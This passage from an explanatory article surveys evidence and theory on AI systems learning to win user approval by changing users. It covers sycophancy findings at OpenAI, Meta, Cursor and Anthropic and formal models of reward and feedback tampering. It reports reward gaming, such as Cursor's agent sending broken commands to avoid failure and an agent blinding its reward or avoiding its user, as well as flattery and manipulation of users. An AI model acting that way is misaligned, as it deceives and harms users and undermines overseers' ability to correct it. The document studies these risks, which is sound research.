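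A later New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a candidate version known inside OpenAI as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. That warning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

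OpenAI says that the released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

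OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. According to the first account, the company would also revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for changing people. In the meal-kit example, the reply that changed the woman's standards scored highest only when training counted her later ratings.

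The episode is good evidence for the first link but provides little evidence about the other two. The update was live for only a few days, and the ratings behind it came from people who had used earlier versions. If the model learned to flatter from those ratings, it was probably because many users already liked agreement.

### Training on hearts and edits

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test by Meta, which trained on the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose first-day reactions had a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

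The team trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. The team randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

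| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and the smaller increase only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.034). Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful but did not get longer. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts, and the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

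The models trained on hearts learned to say goodbye because users often send a heart as they leave. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user was continuing the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

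Cursor routinely trains its coding agent on users' live reactions. Jackson and colleagues report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so a broken command never lowered its reward. The agent learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures. The company is now exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would let a model learn what one group of users rewards.

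An earlier Cursor product shows how approval can rise without any change in users. After Cursor trained its model for suggesting edits on live reactions, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If users worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have raised its acceptance rate mainly by leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

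Other teams use such reactions more cautiously. The team behind Meta's social chatbots, for example, kept them in a supporting role. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who did most of their work at Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central part in training assistants, although developers now also generate much of their training data from written principles. "Human feedback" includes feedback from paid annotators, so the statement doesn't show how much leading chatbots learn from their own users.

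### What agreeable advice does to people

Users' reactions can feed a loop only if the behaviour they reward changes people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this on 2,405 people in the United States. They had first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

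In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an AI model set up either to endorse users about as often as commercial chatbots do or to be critical. In an earlier preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts to limit distress and leave room for people's views to change.

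The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, named source varied (801) | Own dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
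| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Neither the tone of the advice (warm or neutral) nor being told that it came from a person significantly changed how people judged the dispute, although they trusted the advice more when they believed it came from a person. The effects of sycophantic advice were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the sycophantic models as fair or honest. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be one reason for the effects.

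This is strong evidence that a single conversation can change what people believe about a dispute and what they intend to do. But the experiments had no neutral comparison, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical advice making people doubt themselves. The effects were also smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. The team measured the effects right after the advice, so they may fade.

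### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar effects in ordinary use. They used Claude models to grade 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or let the assistant make decisions that should express the user's own values. Their tool allowed them to do this without reading users' chats.

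Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted others because of it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because the graders could detect such cases only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation.

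In conversations that risked encouraging false beliefs, people usually arrived with a suspicion or a hope and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude did, often emphatically, and they built further claims on its answer. Most groups of these conversations became more extreme as they went on. Such a loop can run inside a single conversation without retraining. It is hard to say how much Claude changed these users, though, because many already leaned towards the belief.

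Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of risk. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't be explained only by users rating conversations about relationships more generously. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

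Developers can limit how much these preferences influence the model by training on something other than raw user ratings. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead to a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that most often produced one in a trial. They then sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and picked the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much, so this reward model gave no reliable protection against them. The AI grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

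### Do changed users approve more?

Most people like agreement before they ever talk to a chatbot, so high ratings for sycophantic replies don't show that the replies changed how people rate. Let *A*(*m*, *h*) be the average approval that model *m* receives from people who have spent the past few months using model *h*. When a company replaces an old model with a new one, approval eventually changes by

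$$A(\text{new},\text{new})-A(\text{old},\text{old})=\big[A(\text{new},\text{old})-A(\text{old},\text{old})\big]+\big[A(\text{new},\text{new})-A(\text{new},\text{old})\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from a model that pleases people as they are, and the second is the gain from people having changed. An ordinary A/B test measures only their sum. In a short test the second bracket should be close to zero, because few users have had time to change. To measure the second bracket, a company would have to have two groups use different models for months, then show both groups the same replies and compare their ratings. The published results from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor do not separate the two gains.

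Cheng and colleagues argue that the loop has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, because people rate sycophantic replies higher and companies train for immediate satisfaction. They infer this from ratings that people gave in the same session as the advice. Participants said they would come back, but the researchers did not check whether they did or whether they wanted more agreement the next time.

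The closest evidence for the third link comes from the Claude ratings. Users who showed signs of adopting a false belief gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, and most still expressed the belief rather than regret. The share was well below average among users who had acted against their own values, probably because many already regretted it. Approval may therefore rise when a change goes unnoticed and fall when the user soon sees the damage. But the study compared different people, so those who took on false beliefs may have been easier to please from the start.

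In the datasets of human ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited, raters preferred validating replies more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. The feedback loop would be complete if sycophantic advice makes people surer that they are right, as it did in the experiments, and surer people reward agreement more. Nobody seems to have shown both steps in the same people, and someone can be sure of being right in one quarrel without becoming less open to criticism in general.

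A feedback loop should also produce a trend over time, and the rated Claude conversations show one. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose during 2025, most sharply around June. It rose even within the subjects where such risks were most common, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the trend. The researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but more vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

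Laboratory work has come closer to showing a full loop. In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot found that AI systems trained on people's slightly biased judgements amplified the bias, and that people who then worked with the systems became more biased. However, those systems learned to reproduce judgements and were not rewarded for winning approval.

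### The longer record from recommender systems

Recommenders have learned from users' reactions for much longer than chatbots have, but their record hasn't settled the question, partly because researchers lack access. Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders can seldom monitor a working recommender without its owner's permission, which owners rarely grant for research that could damage their reputation.

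Rising engagement is also ambiguous evidence that a recommender has changed people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that starts people on a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it. Watch time goes up even if nobody's tastes have changed. Tastes also change for other reasons, and researchers can only estimate how the same people's tastes would have changed without the recommender.

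Field experiments have come closest to making that comparison, mostly for political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. This counts against a large effect over a few months but doesn't rule out a slower one, since participants had already used ranked feeds for years and three months without one might not undo the effects.

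Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did find an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They used a browser extension to reorder what volunteers saw on X during the 2024 US election campaign, without needing the platform's permission. Over ten days, reducing hostile political content made people feel warmer towards the opposing party and increasing it made them feel colder, in each case by about two points on a 100-point scale. This shows that a feed's ranking can change how people feel, but the researchers chose the rankings themselves, so it does not show that a system trained on clicks would learn to cause such changes. Neither experiment tested whether a ranked feed makes people's later clicks easier to win, which would follow from Russell's argument.

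## How is tampering with feedback defined mathematically?

Whether a system gains by changing the people who rate it depends partly on those people, who are hard to study. It also depends on how designers have connected the system's actions to its reward, and they can write that connection down exactly. Researchers have used it to define feedback tampering and distinguish it from honest learning about what people want.

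### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with nodes and arrows. A square decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, such as which reply to send. A diamond-shaped utility node stands for something the agent tries to maximise, such as a rating. Round chance nodes stand for everything else that matters, such as the user's mood. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, while a dotted arrow from a node to a decision node means the agent knows the first node's value when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a repeated interaction needs new nodes for each step.

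Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has a reason to influence attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't control who falls ill. Suppose that the recording also adds to the university's storage bill. The lecturer then influences the bill, but has no reason to, because the bill doesn't affect the results. In general, influencing something can be a means to reward only if it lies on a path of arrows from an action to the reward:

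$$\text{decision}\;\rightarrow\;\text{attendance}\;\rightarrow\;\text{test results}$$

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the exact definition. Let *U* be the agent's total utility and *X* the thing it might influence. Write *U* with the subscript *X_d* for the utility if *X* took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some *d* gives

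$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_d}\big]\neq\mathbb{E}\big[U\big]$$

where both averages take into account what the agent observes before it decides.

In the meal-kit example, the reply about timid founders earned an expected 4.3 thumbs-ups over five requests: 0.70 for the first and 0.90 for each of the others. Suppose the chatbot sends the same replies, but the woman's standards stay where vague encouragement would have left them. If every reply then earns an expected 0.70, the total is 3.5. The remaining 0.8 depends on the change in her standards, so the chatbot has an incentive to control them.

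Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. If there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means that at least one set of numbers produces an incentive, but the real numbers may not, because an arrow only means that one thing can depend on another. For example, if lectures about founders had no effect on the woman, the same diagram could still describe her case, but the incentive would be zero.

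Ruling out an incentive to tamper also requires knowing which arrows to leave out of the diagram. A developer who omits the arrow from a chatbot's replies to its raters' standards, because the raters seem hard to influence, has assumed that the incentive is absent without showing it. The diagrams also don't measure the strength of an incentive, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so a path that could earn a thousandth of a thumbs-up looks the same as one that could earn a hundred thumbs-ups.

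The diagram also needs a node for the user's opinions, which are easy to leave out because the system never observes them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about university politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because he noticed his friends in the cover photos. A recommender that records only clicks has identical data on them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Recommendations can change opinions, which affect later clicks, so opinions lie on a path from action to reward.

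Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated recommendations to users who were designed to be open to influence. They found that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, consistently learned to polarise these users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. The result shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn to influence users in this way when they are susceptible, but not how much real people would change.

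### A reward function that the agent can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to define tampering. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step *t* the world is in a state *S_t*, the agent takes an action *A_t*, and the next state depends only on these two. Normally a fixed function of the state gives the reward. Everitt and colleagues let this function change over time and distinguish two rewards:

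$$R_t=R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{(observed)},\qquad R^*_t=R(S_t;\Theta_*)\quad\text{(intended)}$$

Here Θ_* stands for the reward function that the designers want, and Θ_t for the one in use at step *t*, which might be a reward model trained on the feedback so far. The agent receives only the observed reward. The function for the next step comes from the distribution

$$P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t,\Theta_*,S_t,A_t)$$

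This depends on Θ_* because users can correct the function, and on *A_t* because the agent can affect it too. The agent's first action can therefore reach the next reward along two paths:

$$A_1\rightarrow S_2\rightarrow R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow R_2$$

The agent earns reward along the first path by changing the world, for example by finishing a task, and along the second by changing how the world is scored.

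An agent can influence its reward function without tampering, for example by asking its user a sensible question. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that when designers expect the function in use to match the intended one, they rely on certain conditions, explicitly or not, such as the agent not editing the function's code or interfering with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail. Feedback tampering is tampering that influences how people train or update the function.

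This makes the definition precise, but someone still has to choose the conditions. In the meal-kit example, a person has to decide that the lesson about timid founders breaks a condition and the honest review does not.

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The observed reward adds the two numbers after multiplying each by a setting of +1 or −1. The settings start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects both. The grid also has one square for each setting, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its square. The designers assume that the agent will neither avoid the user nor step on those two squares.

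| In the goal area | Observed reward with the initial settings | After the user's correction (the intended reward) | With both settings at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard agent that maximises observed reward sets both settings to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. Since rocks already count as +1, it only needs to step once on the diamond setting's square. It must also stay away from the user, who would undo the change. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 at each step, while the designers get nothing of value. The equivalent in the meal-kit example would be a chatbot that discourages the woman from talking to her accountant.

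Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the input to the reward function as a separate problem. In their example, an agent effectively tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, so the reward function counts diamonds that aren't there. The agent in Lang and colleagues' example did something similar when it hid error messages from its log. The polished praise for the meal-kit plan scores well with a woman who overlooks missing costs, without tampering with anything. The lesson about timid founders changes how she scores replies, so it is the closest match to tampering with the reward function.

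### The child who asks a parent

In the grid, the user always gives the right correction. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents whose reward is whatever they learn from people, even if different people would give different answers. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, and one who wants to be a doctor can expect 1.

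Let *h* be a complete history of what an agent did and observed, and let *P*(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the learning process then gives to reward function *R*. The agent chooses a policy π to maximise

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

It can increase this value by doing better under a given reward function or by steering the learning process towards one that is easier to satisfy.

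Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which possible world μ the agent is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions can then provide evidence about the right reward function but cannot change it. A weaker property concerns only the average. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

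$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. Otherwise it is *riggable*, which the researchers compare to having an incentive to tamper with feedback.

The same child can face any of these situations, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
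|---|---|---|
| They agree, and the answer is equally likely to be banker or doctor | Uninfluenceable | None, since both parents reveal the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is always 50%, but the choice decides the career if the parents disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent |

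When the answers are independent, the child cannot make banking more likely, but isn't learning a fixed fact either. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while a child who asks the father becomes equally certain that medicine is right. No fact about the world in which the parents would give these answers can make both children correct.

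### Rewards lost to rigging

Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child ends up wanting. Asking her still gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father gives 1, so the child asks the mother. The child accepts that sure loss to acquire the goal that is easier to satisfy. Yet asking the mother is the worse choice by either goal, since it gives 9 instead of 10 for someone who wants to be a banker and 0 instead of 1 for someone who wants to be a doctor.

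Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents with Q-learning in a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the starting square, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step costs 0.1, and the answer of the first parent the agent reaches sets its goal. If it asks neither parent, its reward is an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's rewards. To measure true reward, the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. The last column shows what an agent could earn if its reward always followed her answer.

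| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Nominal reward | True reward | Best true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely to be banker or doctor | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

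In the first case, the agent takes four extra steps to hear the mother say "banker", though it could already predict with certainty that she would. It could earn 9.9 by going straight to the money, but under this learning process, banking counts fully only after she has said so.

In the second case, the agent avoids asking because either parent would say "doctor", and asking the father would leave it with a reward of at most 0.7. Without an answer, half of the banker's reward still counts, so taking the money gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. This result depends on how the reward is defined when the agent asks nobody. If not asking counted as "doctor", the agent would still skip the question to save steps, but it would then fetch the stethoscope and earn a true reward of 0.9. A chatbot could face a similar choice if it scored better by assuming that a user wanted reassurance than by asking.

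In the third case the agent asks the father because he is closer. It gets the right goal when the parents agree, but collects the wrong object when they disagree, which happens half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. That is, another policy would have given the agent more reward under every reward function it might learn. The relabelling replaces reward functions with others while preserving averages between them, so the structure of the learning process stays the same.

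The proof constructs the loss directly. If a process is riggable, at some point two actions, *a* and *b*, lead to different expected reward functions. The proof relabels these functions as follows:

| Expected reward function | Reward after *a* | Reward after *b* |
|---|---|---|
| The one the agent learns by choosing *a* | 1 | 2 |
| The one the agent learns by choosing *b* | −1 | 0 |

Choosing *b* gives 1 point more than choosing *a* in both rows. But an agent that chooses *a* also acquires the first reward function and earns 1, while one that chooses *b* acquires the second and earns 0. The agent therefore chooses *a*.

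Whether a riggable agent wastes reward in this way depends on the rewards involved. Without the 1-point penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother, judged by either goal. An unriggable process prevents such losses whatever the rewards, but the theorem shows that a riggable one cannot guarantee this.

### Why a balanced average is not enough

Even an unriggable process can let an agent reverse what it was supposed to learn. Suppose an agent will play chess, and a coin toss decides its colour. If it plays white, it earns 1 point when white wins, and if it plays black, it earns 1 point when black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap these rewards without changing which colour it will play. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent earns its point by losing, which is much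 easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

Something similar could happen with people. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want frank criticism and half want reassurance, and the chatbot could make each group want what the other had wanted. It would gain from this if each group then became easier to please. A company that tracked only the overall share of users who want criticism would see no change, because that share would still be half.

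Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function if they allow enough possible worlds. For the child whose parents answer independently, one such construction assigns the world where both say banker a goal that neither parent recommended: one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Because the two processes have the same expected reward function, they also have the same best behaviour, so describing a manipulable process as learning about the world is not enough to prevent the manipulation.

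### From continual learning to batches

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In a single round of standard RLHF, by contrast, people finish their comparisons before the policy trains, so the diagram has no arrow from the policy's new replies to those people.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* for systems that learn from labelled answers. If people produce the labels independently of the system's answers, the system cannot gain by influencing them. But if the label for a stock forecast is the price after people have traded on that forecast, predicting a company's collapse could help cause it and so make the forecast count as accurate. A paid annotator's comparison is closer to the independent label, whereas a returning user's rating is closer to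 the stock price because the system's earlier replies may have affected it.

A model frozen after training keeps what it learned. Everitt and colleagues call the utility of a frozen agent "a kind of fiction", since the agent no longer receives any reward. But it still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so incentives from training can help predict what it does with users. In a later paper on reward tampering, they expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that collect data and learn in separate phases, but they do not work out the details.

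Retraining on new feedback reopens a path from a model's replies to reward:

$$\text{replies from version }k\rightarrow\text{people and their feedback}\rightarrow\text{new reward model}\rightarrow\text{reward for version }k+1$$

But this path ends at the next version's reward. Version *k*'s replies may influence the feedback, but the path creates an incentive for version *k* only if its training credits those replies with the later reward, as training did in Williams and colleagues' advice setting. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This warning applies more directly to an agent that learns throughout its deployment than to a chatbot whose developers retrain it each month and score each reply separately.

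Influence can build up over several rounds even if no version is rewarded for it. A model can also shape its feedback without changing the people who give it, because it writes the replies they compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write better replies when it mentioned "AI" and worse ones when it didn't. GPT-4.1 compared the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a separate check on replies with similar content, it preferred those without the word 79.4% of the time. But in the training comparisons, the replies that mentioned "AI" were better, so only the preferred reply contained the word in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.1%. Human raters showed a similar pattern. After reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, the share of replies containing "AI" rose from 19.4%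 to 100%.

In this experiment, the model's replies determined what the preference data reinforced, although the raters' standards never changed. Repeated rounds of feedback and training eventually limited the increase, but the model's overall quality then improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the unwanted word into the model, and they leave open whether such links arise naturally. They also distinguish this effect, which they call alignment tampering, from tampering to gain reward. Their model didn't need an incentive to shape the data, because training reinforced the unwanted word along with the better answers.

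Repeated retraining doesn't always make such effects grow. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, models a system whose predictions affect the outcomes it later learns from, such as how long people watch a video. Let *f_t* be the current predictions and *f** the stable signal, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. If α is the strength of the stable signal, β the strength of the model's influence, and δ a penalty on large predictions, then retraining gives

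$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

The predictions converge if |β| < 1 + δ. With α = 1, β = 1.5 and no penalty (δ = 0), an error in the first model grows by half each round. Raising δ to 1 makes the error shrink by a quarter each round, and the predictions approach twice the stable signal, so they rank the videos correctly.

If approval works in a similar way, retraining could gradually remove a model's accidental early biases, but not a steady human preference for agreement, which would be part of the stable signal. Retraining could also favour subjects on which the model has more influence. Suppose coding help and personal advice both have a stable signal of 1, but β is 0.2 for coding and 0.8 for advice. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1.25 for coding and 5 for advice.

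It is unclear how well this applies to RLHF. Hardt's basic model assumes that influence grows in proportion to the current predictions, and has no agent that chooses actions to influence people. An earlier theorem about repeated retraining requires that small changes in a model cause only small changes in its future data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that RLHF generally fails this condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy and therefore the replies that people compare next.

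Hardt's stable signal and Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable learning both require a target that the system cannot change. If a chatbot can change what its users want, someone must first decide which of their preferences to use as that target.

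## Whose preferences should count if the system can change them?

Everitt and colleagues' definition of feedback tampering assumes one intended reward function, but the woman with the meal kits has no such fixed standard. She sincerely judges her accountant's note one way before the chatbot's lesson about timid founders and another way after it. Anyone who calls this change tampering has to explain why her earlier judgement should outrank the later one, since later judgements are sometimes better.

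### A judge who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). At each step *t* the world is in a state *s_t* and the person is in a cognitive state θ_t, which covers everything that affects how they judge outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action *a_t* can change both:

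$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{T}(\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, which can evaluate any step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. People make such evaluations, for example, when they decide in the morning how much they should drink that evening.

To define influence, the model compares a policy π with an inactive policy, π_noop, that always does nothing. The system influences the person over *H* steps if it changes how their cognitive state is likely to develop:

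$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

In this model, an influence incentive can arise even if the influence is only a side effect. A simpler baseline would be the person as they were at the start, but Carroll and colleagues rejected it in their 2023 paper on manipulation because people change anyway, often for the better. Inaction can also be hard to define, since a recommender has to show something. In one example, the 2024 team counts showing ordinary news as inaction, and admits that this is somewhat arbitrary.

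Let *EU*_θ(π) be the total reward that a person in state θ would expect from policy π. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is the best one for every cognitive state the person could reach:

$$\nexists\,\pi\;\text{ such that }\;EU_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}EU_\theta(\pi')\;\text{ for all }\theta$$

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Suppose a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His two selves judge each step as follows.

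| Who judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Before Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he wants never to be shown conspiracy material, even if he later comes to believe it. Once converted, he wants to keep seeing it even if he later loses interest. It is therefore unclear which of his preferences should count.

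One way to choose a policy is to add up the approval Bob gives at each step. Converting him scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(*H* − 1) − 100, while leaving him alone scores 10*H*. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30) and ten (800 to 100). Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

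Original Bob's points can be weighed against converted Bob's only if a point means the same thing to both selves. With that assumption, a defender of this objective could argue that the system should convert Bob because, if the numbers are right, converted Bob gains more than original Bob loses. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the same assumption favors influence that both selves oppose. The original self gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, and the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points. The best policy under this objective influences the person nine times and stops at the last step, which earns 185 because the influenced self gives higher scores to both options.

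Original Bob could protect himself by giving conversion a much lower score, but converted Bob could respond by raising his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop. Treating Bob as having a single reward function that takes his cognitive state as an input doesn't help, since someone still has to decide which state's judgement to use for each step.

### The reluctant poet

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he starts out in his original state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard keeps him one. If he lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting his preferences again may not help, because a locked-in Bob would express the same preferences.

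This objective may still lead a system to change people's preferences, even though it ignores any later ones. A case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows how. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike the life.

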